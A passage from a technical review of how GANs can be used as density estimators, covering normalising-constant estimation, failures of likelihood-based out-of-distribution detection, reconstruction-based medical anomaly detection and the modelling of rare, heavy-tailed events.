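p(x) = exp(f(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(f(x)) dx

The average log-likelihood of the data is E_data[f(x)] − log Z. Computing Z exactly would mean integrating over every possible image. However, for any distribution q with a density,

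log Z ≥ E_q[f(x)] + H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of q. The two sides differ by KL(q ‖ p), so they are equal when q matches the model. If a generator supplies q and learns to raise the right-hand side, maximum likelihood training becomes the game

max over f, min over G of { E_data[f(x)] − E_z[f(G(z))] − H(p_g) }

The first two terms are the Wasserstein GAN objective without the limit on how steep the critic can be. As in PresGAN, the entropy term discourages the generator from collapsing onto the highest-scoring outputs.

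Suppose f gives A a score of 0 and B a score of log 3. The model's probabilities are then 1/4 and 3/4, and log Z is log 4, or 1.386. A generator that always produces B has an average score of 1.099 and zero entropy, for a total of 1.099. A generator that produces A a quarter of the time has a lower average score, 0.824, but its entropy of 0.562 brings the total to 1.386, the maximum. Without the entropy term, always producing B would be best.

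At the ideal solution, the energy-based score f equals log p_data plus a constant, while an ordinary discriminator's score would be zero everywhere. The energy-based score can therefore rank images by density even if the normalizing constant Z is unknown. Z is needed only to obtain a density value or compare different models.

### Abbasnejad and colleagues' density estimator

Abbasnejad, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *A Generative Adversarial Density Estimator*, trained GANs in this way. They estimated the generator's entropy from its Jacobian J as

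H(p_g) = H(p_z) + the average of ½ log det(JᵀJ)

where H(p_z) is the entropy of the prior. To save computation, they replaced the log-determinant with a few terms of a series and used only a random selection of the generator's outputs.

This formula requires different codes to give different outputs, which Abbasnejad and colleagues assumed for the theory but did not enforce. More seriously, if the latent code is shorter than the image, the formula gives the entropy along the generator manifold. The entropy in pixel space is then minus infinity, so the inequality for log Z provides no useful bound. Substituting the finite entropy along the manifold does not restore the bound.

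Even when the generator has a density in pixel space, a mismatch between the generator and the model makes the estimate of log Z too low and the log-likelihood too high. The 2019 paper calls its estimate of the normaliser an upper bound in one place and a lower bound in another. The inequality makes it a lower bound, so the method tends to overestimate the likelihood, whereas annealed importance sampling tends to underestimate it.

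On MNIST, Abbasnejad and colleagues reported a negative log-likelihood of 82.39 nats, compared with 87.88 for a variational autoencoder and 79.78 for the best model in their table. The direction of the error makes this result hard to interpret. The figures are also not comparable with the log-densities that Wu and colleagues estimated. The published scores for the other models appear to treat each pixel as black or white, which would make them probabilities rather than densities.

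A second version of the model averages over many plausible settings of the network's parameters, which also gives a measure of uncertainty. This version assigned the lowest probability to 1s and 7s, whereas the pixel regressor of Krusinga and colleagues gave its highest scores to 1s. The two methods estimate different kinds of density, but they give opposite results for 1s, which are among the simplest images in the dataset.

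The entropy term improved variety less than the theory might suggest. On StackedMNIST, the generator produced 125 of the 1,000 kinds of image, or 142 in the second version, compared with 99 for DCGAN. R3GAN later produced all 1,000 without an explicit entropy term.

### Estimating the normalising constant

If the generator has a computable density in pixel space, a user can estimate Z by importance sampling. The method averages a weight over generated samples:

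Z = average of exp(f(y)) / p_g(y) over samples y from the generator

In the previous example, exp(f) is 1 for A and 3 for B, so Z is 4. If the generator produces A 80% of the time, the weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 for A and 3/0.2 = 15 for B. Their average is 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 15 = 4, but most samples give 1.25. If the generator matches the model, every weight is 4, so one sample is enough to find Z.

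If the generator never produces B, every weight is 1. The estimate is then perfectly stable but four times too low, so every density computed from the model is four times too high. Drawing more samples would not reveal the error. Importance sampling therefore requires a generator that produces every outcome with nonzero probability under the model, in roughly the right proportions.

Ben-Dov, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Likelihood Estimation With One-Way Flows*, use this calculation to reinterpret the Wasserstein GAN. If Z is estimated from a single sample y, log Z becomes f(y) − log p_g(y). The second term does not depend on the discriminator's parameters, so it drops out of the discriminator's training, and the objective becomes that of a Wasserstein critic.

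They propose averaging several weighted samples, which they describe as an unbiased estimate. The average is unbiased for Z, but training uses log Z, and the logarithm of the estimate is too low on average. In the example with 80% As, estimates of log Z from a single sample average 0.72, while the true value is 1.39. More samples reduce this error but don't remove it.

### LED and one-way flows

The same group described an earlier version of the method in *LED* (Ben-Dov, Gupta and colleagues, 2022). Importance sampling needs p_g only at generated samples, whose latent codes are known, so the generator must have a tractable Jacobian determinant, but its inverse does not have to be computed. Ben-Dov and colleagues started with a short latent code and added random numbers in later layers so that a density in pixel space could exist. They replaced ReLUs with a smooth function that always increases,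 because a ReLU discards information.

Some layers still required approximations. For layers that reduced the number of values, for instance, they assumed that each pixel follows a Gaussian distribution given its neighbour. They also changed the discriminator to assign lower density to inputs that vary in directions its layers normally ignore, since real images should vary little in those directions.

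LED allows an unusually direct test of whether training succeeded, because the generator and the discriminator each assign a density to a generated image, and the two would agree if it had. On MNIST, with 256 samples for estimating Z, the generator assigned its own images an average of 1.0 bits per pixel and the discriminator assigned them 8.5, a difference of about 5,300 nats for a 32 × 32 image.

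This difference estimates KL(p_g ‖ p), which should be close to zero for importance sampling to work. A difference of thousands of nats means a few extreme weights determine Z. The discriminator's score of 0.53 bits per pixel for real test images is therefore weak evidence of a good density, although Ben-Dov and colleagues present it as better than the state of the art. Like any log-density, the score also depends on how the pixel values are scaled.

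The one-way flow of 2024 has a simpler generator. It adds all the extra random numbers at the start, after which no layer has fewer values than the image. To avoid computing the determinant of a very large Jacobian, Ben-Dov and colleagues choose a random direction v of length 1 and use the approximation

log |det J| ≈ n log ‖Jv‖

where n is the number of pixel values. The approximation is exact if J stretches every direction equally, but it can otherwise fail badly. Suppose n is 3,072 and J doubles half the directions and halves the others. The true log-determinant is 0. A random direction mixes all of them, so the estimate is about 1,160 nats.

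The same approximation weakens the protection against flattening. If a generator leaves 3,071 directions unchanged and completely flattens the last one, the true log-determinant is minus infinity, but the estimate typically falls by only about 0.5 nats. Ben-Dov and colleagues argue that maximising the log-determinant keeps the Jacobian at full rank, and they did not see it approach singularity in practice, but their argument applies much more to the exact determinant than to their estimate.

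In two dimensions they computed the determinant exactly, and the results were better. The generator covered all 25 clusters in a grid, compared with about 16 for LED, and the discriminator gave high density to every cluster. Samples from the generator also gave a more accurate estimate of Z than Gaussian samples did, and fewer were needed.

For photographs, most of the evidence concerns sample quality. Estimating Z with one sample gave an FID of 42.4 on CIFAR-10, compared with 61 for a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty and 95 for the flow model Glow. Using two samples worsened the FID to 51.2. The discriminator's scores had similar distributions on training and test images, which is some evidence against memorisation. Higher-quality images tended to receive higher scores.

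Ben-Dov and colleagues also report that the estimates of Z for CIFAR-10 and for celebrity photographs stabilized as the number of samples grew. As the two-outcome example shows, a stable estimate can still be wrong. A more informative test would compare the generator's and the discriminator's densities on the same images, as in the LED experiments.

### Uses that do not require a density

The density ratio can improve a GAN's samples even if p_g is unknown. In the original two-outcome example, the ratio is 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B. Keeping every B but only a quarter of the As leaves equal numbers of each, as in the real data.

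Che, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Your GAN Is Secretly an Energy-Based Model*, sample in the latent space instead. Weighting latent codes in proportion to

p(z) × D(G(z)) / (1 − D(G(z)))

corrects the frequencies of the generated images when the discriminator is accurate. The calculation uses the density of the prior, so it works even if the generator has no density in pixel space. It cannot restore a kind of image that the generator never produces, and the result is a weight for each latent code, not a density for each image.

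Eghbal-zadeh and Widmer (2017), in *Likelihood Estimation for Generative Adversarial Networks*, used the discriminator's output before its final activation to judge sample quality. They fitted a Gaussian to the output values for real images, then compared its density at the average value for a batch of real images with its density at the average for a batch of generated ones. On CIFAR-10, the two densities became more similar as the samples visibly improved.

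This worked only with the discriminator's weights restricted to between −0.02 and 0.02. Without the restriction, the values for real and generated images did not move closer together as the samples improved. Averaging also hides a lack of variety. If half the real images have a value of −1 and half have a value of 1, a generator whose images all have a value of 0 gets a perfect score, because both averages are 0.

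The score is the density of a value computed by the discriminator, not a likelihood of the input image as the paper's title suggests. Very different images can have the same value, so converting the score into a density over images would require knowing how probability is distributed among the images that share each value, which the discriminator does not provide.

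## What the estimates say about unusual inputs

A density score for individual images could help flag out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. The user would set a threshold and treat any image with a lower density as unusual. In practice, the score is weak evidence of whether an image is unusual. A GAN trained on photographs of birds, for example, gave higher densities to house numbers than to birds. Better estimates would not fully solve the problem, because even the exact density depends on how the user encodes the images.

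### The typical set

A standard Gaussian with 100 dimensions has its highest density at the origin. The log-density falls by half the squared distance from the origin. That squared distance averages 100 for a random draw, so the log-density is about 50 nats higher at the origin than at a typical draw. Yet nearly all draws lie at a distance of about 10 from the origin, and the chance that one falls within a distance of 1 is roughly 10⁻⁸⁰.

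The difference arises because a thin shell at distance 10 has 10⁹⁹ times the volume of an equally thin shell at distance 1, while its probability density is lower by a factor of only about 3 × 10²¹. The outer shell therefore holds far more of the probability.

The typical set consists of the points whose negative log-density is close to the entropy, which is the average for random draws. For this Gaussian, the entropy is 141.9 nats, and the negative log-density of a draw has a standard deviation of about 7 nats. The negative log-density at the origin is 91.9 nats, about seven standard deviations below the average, so a test that flags only low densities would not flag it.

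Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that image models can assign high density to images they are unlikely to generate. They pointed to a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. An all-black image had the highest density of any input tested, but nobody had seen the model generate one.

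### How re-encoding changes the ranking

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has a density of 2x. The density is 0.4 at x = 0.2 and 1.6 at x = 0.8, so 0.2 looks more unusual. If the user stores y = x⁴ instead, the change-of-variables rule divides each density by 4x³. The densities of the same two cases become 12.5 and 0.78, so x = 0.8 now looks more unusual. Storing x² would make every density equal to 1.

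Multiplying every value by the same number would not change how inputs rank by density, because it changes all densities by the same factor. But for a GAN with observation noise of fixed width, rescaling only some of the values can change the ranking. For example, doubling the scale of one colour channel quadruples the penalty for errors in that channel.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) proved in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that the problem is general. If the data density is positive throughout a convex region, an invertible re-encoding that changes only one coordinate can give the points almost any chosen set of densities. In two or more dimensions, another re-encoding can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an unusual one without changing the overall distribution. Knowing that the data follow a standard Gaussian in some latent space is therefore not enough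 to identify the unusual points.

Their example with coloured pixels shows how a perfect density can conflict with intuition about which inputs are unusual. Nearly all the pixels are black or almost black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as unusual. But the blacks are spread over a volume of colour space 1,000 times larger than the whites occupy, so the two groups have the same density. The dark grey has a tenth of that density, so a density threshold flags only the grey pixels.

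Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data, an anomaly detector's decision should not change when the data are re-encoded invertibly. Density thresholds and typicality tests both fail this requirement. Real encodings also reflect choices unrelated to anomaly detection, such as a camera's colour response or the method used to shrink a photograph. The probability of a region does not change under re-encoding, but a user who relies on it must first decide which region an input belongs to.

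### High scores for unfamiliar images

The best-known failures involve models with a computable likelihood. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the normalising flow Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The negative log-likelihood was 3.46 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 on SVHN, so the average log-likelihood of an SVHN image was about 2,300 nats higher. A Glow model trained on clothing similarly assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits, at 1.83 bits per dimension compared with 2.96 for new pictures of clothing.

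The researchers found the same pattern in variational autoencoders and in PixelCNN, an autoregressive model. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference. Images of a single colour received the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model. The effect was not symmetric, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers. The researchers left out GANs because evaluating their likelihood was an open problem.

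### Searching for training images in modern GANs

In *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, Friedman and Weiss (2024) extended these tests to GANs with realistic samples and low FIDs, including StyleGAN-XL and BigGAN. They first tested whether the generator manifold passes through the training images by running GAN inversion about four times on each image, starting each run from the best of about 500 random samples.

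The search usually found an almost identical output for images that the GAN had generated. It found realistic but different images for training images, with errors typically ten times as large. For a photograph of a bird, for example, it found a picture of another bird. The success on generated images is good evidence that the search works when an exact match exists, although it might still miss the closest output for a real photograph. Friedman and Weiss searched only the original latent space of the StyleGAN models, because the prior defines the distribution there.

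The distance from an image to its reconstruction served as an outlier score. The outliers were house numbers and images of a single colour. Performance was measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random outlier gets a more suspicious score than a random normal image; guessing gives 0.5. Most of the GANs did worse than guessing, even with a distance measure designed to match human perception. With the same measure, simply comparing each image with its nearest training image always did better than guessing.

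A StyleGAN-XL model trained on blue herons reconstructed an image's layout and main colours but not its subject. For example, it reconstructed the background of a photograph of a sports car but left out the car. As a result, many photographs of cars had about the same reconstruction error as photographs of birds. Plain images and some images of house numbers had smaller errors than photographs of birds.

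### Likelihoods of modern GANs

Distance to the manifold doesn't measure how often the generator produces outputs nearby. Friedman and Weiss accounted for this by adding Gaussian observation noise and estimating the likelihood with annealed importance sampling. They used four runs of 500 steps per image, far fewer than Wu and colleagues had used on MNIST, but found that most estimates had levelled off by then.

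| Model | Training data | Log-likelihood, bits per dimension (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | CIFAR-10 | −7.27 | 1.88 |
| BigGAN-DiffAug | CIFAR-10 | −6.68 | 8.7 |
| DDPM++, a diffusion model | CIFAR-10 | −2.99 | 2.92 |
| StyleGAN-XL | ImageNet | −7.29 | 1.94 |
| BigGAN | ImageNet | −7.59 | 8.54 |

On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL had a better FID than DDPM++, but its log-likelihood was only 0.73 bits per dimension above a uniform model's score of −8. The GAN with the worse FID had the better likelihood.

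The GAN's score can't be compared directly with that of DDPM++, because it depends heavily on the added noise. For StyleGAN-XL on CIFAR-10, the noise had a variance of 0.018, or a standard deviation of about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. A Gaussian this wide has such a low peak that no image could score above −6.43 bits per dimension, even if the generator reproduced it exactly. An image with the typical reconstruction error could score at most −7.15. The noise and the reconstruction error therefore account for nearly all of the reported −7.27, and DDPM++ has no such limit.

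Friedman and Weiss set the variance of the noise to the average squared reconstruction error on training images, which they describe as the maximum likelihood choice. The noise is wide because the reconstructions are poor. It also treats errors in neighbouring pixels as independent, as in the variational autoencoders described earlier. The figures show that a GAN with this simple noise is a poor density model, but they do not measure how much a more flexible noise model would help. Friedman and Weiss acknowledge that the noise model may be too simple and consider it most informative for comparing GANs with one another.

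Comparing different images under the same GAN avoids part of this objection, since the noise is the same for all of them. The bird model gave higher likelihoods to house numbers and single-colour images than to new photographs of birds. The bird photographs with the highest likelihoods had low contrast and large flat areas. Friedman and Weiss confirmed this by measuring variation within 8 × 8 pixel patches, which was lower in images with higher likelihoods.

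These rankings still depend strongly on reconstruction error. Under the noise model, a perfectly reconstructed CIFAR-10 image can gain about 1,500 nats over one with typical error. Plain images can score well because the generator reproduces them easily, even if it rarely produces anything like them.

Friedman and Weiss tested whether training images belong to the GAN's typical set. They estimated the entropy from images the GAN generated and set a margin that 95% of batches of 50 generated images would fall within. The average log-likelihood of the training images fell outside this margin for every GAN, and in some cases images of house numbers came closer to it than the training images did.

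This result may largely repeat the finding that the GANs cannot reconstruct their training images. The paper scores generated images but does not mention adding observation noise to them. If none was added, the generated images are not samples from the model whose likelihood the test uses, and their CIFAR-10 scores would be about 1,500 nats too high. Training images would then fail the test because of their reconstruction errors, even if those errors matched the noise model perfectly.

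### Accurate densities or estimation errors?

Researchers disagree about why unfamiliar images score so highly. Krusinga and colleagues, whose regressor also ranked simple images highest, argue that the densities are often accurate but hard to interpret. In their view, simple images lie in a region of very high density but such small volume that it holds little probability, so the GAN rarely generates them.

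In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues gave a related explanation for flows. If a log-density falls off as −x²/2 around the mean, data with a variance of 1 have an average log-density of −0.5, apart from a constant, while data with the same mean and a variance of 0.25 average −0.125. The less varied data score higher even if the model fits the more varied data perfectly. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so they "sit inside" CIFAR-10. Reducing the contrast of images also raised their likelihoods.

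Nalisnick and colleagues thought the models were capturing low-level statistics instead of the subject of an image, but said they could not conclude that the models were at fault. Krusinga and colleagues overstate this conclusion when they cite the work as blaming inaccurate estimation.

In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) traced this failure to the architecture of flows. Each layer of the flows they studied predicts some pixels from the others, subtracts the prediction and multiplies the remainder by a scale factor. The logarithm of that factor is added to the log-likelihood. If more accurate predictions reduce a pixel's error from 0.1 to 0.01, the layer can multiply the remainder by a factor ten times as large, which adds 2.3 nats. Neighbouring pixels are similar in most images, so a flow trained on clothing can also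 predict the pixels of a digit and assign the digit a high likelihood.

To test this explanation, Kirichenko and colleagues made the prediction networks pass their information through a narrow layer, which limited their use of local detail. A flow trained on clothing then gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing. A similar change to a flow trained on faces improved the ranking, but house numbers still scored slightly higher than faces.

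Flows can learn to separate two datasets if researchers train them to lower the likelihood of one dataset. Ordinary maximum likelihood training does not include this objective. Kirichenko and colleagues proved that two models can give the same densities to every training image but very different densities to other images. The architecture and training procedure therefore influence how a model distributes the remaining probability.

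In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue more directly for estimation error. They consider it reasonable to assume that the process behind CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, however many images it generated. Under that assumption, the true density of house-number images is zero, and any positive estimate is an error.

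A model can give unusual images a higher probability than real ones with little effect on the usual test results. Suppose the data consist of a million equally likely images, and a model moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 images of another kind. Each of those images then has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than each real image. Yet the average log-likelihood of the real images falls by only 0.01 nats, and 99% of the model's samples are correct. If there are only 100 images of the other kind, moving just 0.01% of the probability gives each of them the same one-in-a-million probability.

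Zhang and colleagues also question the use of typical sets to identify abnormal inputs. In a long sequence of independent coin flips, each with a 75% chance of heads, all heads is the most likely single sequence, but it lies outside the typical set. Replacing one typical sequence with it would give a set of the same size and slightly greater probability. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore do not alone justify treating everything outside it as abnormal.

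Zhang and colleagues assume that CIFAR-10 and house-number images never overlap, though they acknowledge that this cannot be tested. The assumption also matters for the argument about encoding, because if an image's true density is zero, no re-encoding can raise that density above an ordinary image's. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere, and that unusual inputs may have a small but nonzero probability.

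For modern GANs, the evidence favours estimation error as at least a large part of the explanation. A model that cannot reproduce its own training images is unlikely to have an accurate density, whatever density it assigns to images of house numbers. Correcting the error would still leave the density dependent on the encoding, so the two explanations are compatible. Krusinga and colleagues' proposal to score latent codes instead also has this dependence, as described earlier.

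Changing the representation can still help in practice. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on 1,792 features from an image classifier instead of on pixels. Flows trained on the features of faces or house numbers detected the other datasets almost perfectly. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 features did worse, with an AUROC of only 73% for detecting house numbers.

### Corrected likelihood scores

Other researchers have kept the likelihood but changed how they use it. The typicality test that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019 flags both unusually high and unusually low likelihoods:

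1. Estimate the entropy as the average negative log-likelihood of the training data.
2. Compute the same average for a batch of new inputs.
3. Flag the batch if the two averages differ by more than nearly all random batches of validation data do.

Larger batches make the test more sensitive. For the 100-dimensional Gaussian, the negative log-density of a single draw varies by about 7 nats, while the average over 50 draws varies by only about 1. A shift of 4 nats would be hard to detect in one input but obvious in the batch average. Kirichenko and colleagues object that inputs in most applications do not arrive in batches that are entirely normal or entirely abnormal. They also note that the test fails if unfamiliar data have the same distribution of likelihoods as the training data.

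The test detected several of the difficult datasets, but its performance on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when the test works, it may be compensating for a known estimation error, because images whose estimated likelihoods are too high lie far from the training average.

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) compares two models by subtracting the log-likelihood under a background model from the log-likelihood under the main model. The background model learns from perturbed training data, so it captures general statistics, such as large plain areas, without learning much about the subject. A plain area that raises both likelihoods therefore has little effect on the difference.

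Like any density ratio, this score does not depend on the encoding. However, the user must choose a background distribution, which amounts to guessing what unusual inputs look like. A GAN's discriminator also estimates a density ratio, but its background consists of the GAN's own samples, which are supposed to resemble the data.

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* replaces the background model with an ordinary image compressor. The score is the negative log-likelihood minus the size of the compressed image, both in bits per dimension, and a higher score is more suspicious. Suppose a photograph has a negative log-likelihood of 3.5 and a compressed size of 5.5, while a plain image from another source has values of 2.4 and 3.0. The plain image has the higher likelihood, but it is more suspicious under the corrected score, which is −0.6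 for the plain image and −2.0 for the photograph.

*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compared these corrections on a variational autoencoder trained on Fashion-MNIST. The figures below are AUROCs, and the last column shows results for the paper's own method.

| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood alone | Likelihood ratio | Complexity correction | Frequency regularisation |
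|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 | 0.909 |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 0.630 | 0.967 | 0.629 | 0.887 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Photographs of scenes (LSUN) | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 | 1.000 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 | 1.000 |

The complexity correction solved the problem with MNIST digits but made random noise undetectable. Noise has a low likelihood, which should mark it as unusual, but it also compresses badly, so subtracting the compressed size offsets the low likelihood. The likelihood ratio detected noise perfectly but was little better than guessing on house numbers.

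Zhang and colleagues proved that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. Except in degenerate cases, any score that reduces an input to a single number has exactly the same distribution on the data as on some different distribution of inputs. For example, moving every point of a two-dimensional Gaussian onto a diagonal line, while keeping each point's distance from the origin, gives a very different distribution. The points still have the same densities under the original Gaussian. A detector therefore needs an assumption about which unusual inputs matter.

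*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that the earlier corrections all rely on one or a few numbers derived from the overall likelihood. Its method instead uses the likelihoods from many parts of a model, again for batches of inputs. Applying any of these corrections to an ordinary GAN would first require an estimate of its likelihood.

### Detecting anomalies by reconstruction

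Most anomaly detectors built on GANs look for what the generator fails to reproduce instead of estimating densities. AnoGAN introduced this approach in 2017, according to *Scale-Aware Contrastive Reverse Distillation for Unsupervised Medical Anomaly Detection* (2025). In a typical medical application, researchers train the GAN only on healthy scans. For a new scan, they find the latent code that gives the closest output and subtract this output from the scan. If the GAN can produce only healthy tissue, the difference should reveal a lesion.

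In 2019, f-AnoGAN replaced this search with a faster encoder and added a Wasserstein objective to stabilize training. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025), a review of work on brain scans, found that f-AnoGAN was the most commonly used GAN framework.

The method assumes that the generator can reproduce healthy scans closely. A similar assumption failed in Friedman and Weiss's experiments, but it may hold better in medicine because scans of one organ are much more alike than photographs of birds. The generator must still reproduce every healthy detail without reproducing the lesion. *CFR-Net* (2026) describes this tension as a general difficulty for reconstruction methods, especially when a subtle lesion is intertwined with normal anatomy.

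*Unsupervised anomaly detection using Bayesian flow networks* (2025) compared four methods on brain PET scans, and the two least able to detect anomalies failed in different ways. f-AnoGAN reconstructed healthy scans poorly, whereas the diffusion model AnoDDPM reconstructed them well but also reproduced much of the simulated disease. The most successful method, a Bayesian flow network, kept the details of each patient's brain while replacing the abnormal areas with healthy-looking tissue.

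Newer methods have also overtaken GANs at locating lesions. *Reconstruction-Shift Discrimination via Mask-Guided Latent Diffusion for Medical Anomaly Detection* (2026) tested several methods, including f-AnoGAN, on brain MRI and breast ultrasound images. Its own diffusion-based method gave the best results on all four datasets, and older autoencoders and GANs did substantially worse, especially on brain MRI. Matching the older results may not require a GAN. *In-batch Relational Features Enhance Precision in An Unsupervised Medical Anomaly Detection Task* (2026) reports that a baseline autoencoder separated normal from abnormal brain scans about as well as earlier published methods, including f-AnoGAN.

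Reconstruction remains useful because it shows where an image looks abnormal, which a single likelihood cannot do. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* used it to locate the parts of scans that had caused a liver-outlining program to fail. On abdominal CT scans, a reconstruction score based on the Wasserstein distance worked better than one based on the mean squared error.

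## Estimating the probability of rare events

A user can estimate the probability of a class of outcomes, such as days with more than a given amount of rain, by drawing samples from the generator and finding the fraction that belong to the class. This doesn't require a density, and unlike a density score for a single odd input, the estimate doesn't depend on how the user encodes the data. But rare outcomes require many samples, and the fraction measures how often the generator produces the outcome, which may differ greatly from how often it really occurs.

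### The cost of counting

If the generator produces an outcome with probability p, the fraction of n samples with that outcome has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. When p is small, the typical relative error is about 1/√(np). An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 occurrences, which means 100 million samples for an outcome with a probability of one in a million. At 1,000 samples per second, generating them takes about 28 hours.

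If none of n samples from the generator shows the outcome, the generator's probability of producing it could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For three million samples, that limit is about one in a million.

The user must also recognise the outcome reliably. Adding up the rain on a map is easy, but finding a rare kind of object in generated photographs requires a classifier. If the object appears in one photograph in a million and the classifier wrongly flags one ordinary photograph in 10,000, it will produce about 100 false detections for every photograph that contains the object.

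### Why training barely notices rare outcomes

More samples reduce the sampling error but not the generator's own error, which can be far larger. Suppose an outcome has a real probability ε of one in a million, and a generator never produces it but otherwise matches the data. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then only about (ε/2) log 2, or 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ nats, so the omission would barely affect the generator's loss even with an ideal discriminator. The KL divergence from the data to the generator, however, is infinite, as it is whenever a generator omits a possible outcome, however rare.

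In practice, maximum likelihood training has a smaller advantage. The divergence is infinite only if the generator never produces the outcome. If the generator produces it a tenth as often as it should, the KL divergence is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ nats. Neither objective can respond to an outcome that is missing from the training data, and a set of 60,000 examples has about a 6% chance of containing this one. Even if a set of a million examples contains it once, a discriminator trained on batches of 64 real examples receives it only about once every 15,600 batches.

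### Why the tails are too thin

A generator's architecture also limits how often it can produce extreme values. Suppose the generator has a Lipschitz constant L, so moving the latent code by a distance of 1 moves the output by at most L. Take any 1-Lipschitz measurement of the output, such as the value of one pixel. If the latent codes are Gaussian, a standard result in probability theory gives

P(measurement exceeds its mean by t or more) ≤ exp(−t² / 2L²)

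The limit is about 4 in a million for t = 5L and about 2 × 10⁻²² for t = 10L, however many latent numbers the generator has.

Many real quantities, including some financial losses, have much heavier tails. Under a power law, doubling the threshold always divides the probability of exceeding it by the same factor, for example 4. Doubling the threshold from 5L to 10L divides the limit above by about 2 × 10¹⁶. A generator with a large L can imitate a power law over the range of the training data, but beyond that range it must eventually underestimate the probability of larger values.

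Huster, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Pareto GAN*, showed how the choice of latent code determines the tail of the output. If the codes are bounded, so are the outputs. They trained a GAN with bounded codes on a mixture of two Cauchy distributions, whose tails are so heavy that they have no mean. Every sample they generated lay between −15 and 15, whereas a single standard Cauchy distribution has about 4% of its probability outside that range. They also proved that if the code is a single Gaussian number and the network is built from ReLUs or similar units, an unbounded output has a Gaussian tail. Exponentiating the output, a common remedy, makes the tail heavier, but it still doesn't follow a power law.

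### Heavy-tailed latent codes

Far from the origin, a ReLU network is linear, so it stretches and shifts the tail of its input without changing the tail's shape. Huster and colleagues therefore replaced the Gaussian codes with

z = (U^(−ξ) − 1) / ξ

where U is uniform between 0 and 1, and the tail index ξ sets how heavy the tail is. This is a generalised Pareto distribution, which statisticians use to describe the extremes of many kinds of data. With ξ = 1, z exceeds 99 one time in 100 and 9,999 one time in 10,000. For a standard Gaussian number, the corresponding values are only 2.3 and 3.7.

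The researchers estimated ξ from the training data. For data with several variables, they raised each output to its own power, so that each could have a different tail. They also had to change the loss, because the earth mover's distance between two distributions can be infinite if their tails are heavy enough. Taking a root of the distance between points prevents this. With a square root, for example, a distance of 10,000 counts as 100.

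Huster and colleagues trained on less than 10% of each dataset and tested on most of the rest, which contained more extreme values. The table gives the gap between the real and generated tails on logarithmic scales for two of their four datasets.

| Latent codes | Time between keystrokes | Wikipedia page views |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 67.8 | 10.3 |
| Gaussian | 59.5 | 8.6 |
| Gaussian, with exponentiated output | 41.0 | 9.5 |
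| Generalised Pareto | 21.1 | 4.5 |

The Pareto codes also gave the best tails for connections in a social network and for daily changes in US share prices. On artificial data with 1,000 variables, they did better than Gaussian codes only when combined with the modified loss. The average gap was 28 with Pareto codes and the modified loss, 132 with Gaussian codes, and 197 with Pareto codes and the ordinary loss.

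The shape of the tail, however, comes from the estimate of ξ, not from adversarial training, and small errors in ξ greatly change the probabilities far into the tail. The probability of a value more than 100 times the distribution's scale is about 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ if ξ is 0.5 and 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ if ξ is 0.4.

### Training on extremes

Bhatia, Jain and Hooi (2020), in *ExGAN*, trained a GAN to produce extreme examples on demand. Their data were daily maps of US rainfall from 2010 to 2016, and they ranked the maps by total rainfall. Few days are extreme, so they shifted the training set towards the extremes in ten rounds:

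1. Train a GAN on the current set.
2. Keep only the most extreme real maps, cutting their number by a quarter in each round.
3. Restore the set to its original size with the most extreme maps from a large generated batch.

After ten rounds, only 5.6% of the maps were real. The researchers then fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the rainfall totals and trained a final GAN that takes the desired total as an input. To request a day with a probability of 0.0001, the user divides this by 0.056 to get its probability in the shifted set, about 0.0018. The fitted distribution converts that probability into a rainfall total for the generator.

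ExGAN produced 100 maps in 0.002 seconds at every probability level. The baseline, an ordinary GAN whose user discards unsuitable maps, took 7.6 seconds at a probability of 0.01 and produced no suitable map in an hour at 0.001. If the only difficulty were having to generate ten times as many maps, 100 suitable ones at 0.001 should have taken about 76 seconds. The ordinary GAN therefore seems to produce maps of such days far less often than the days occur.

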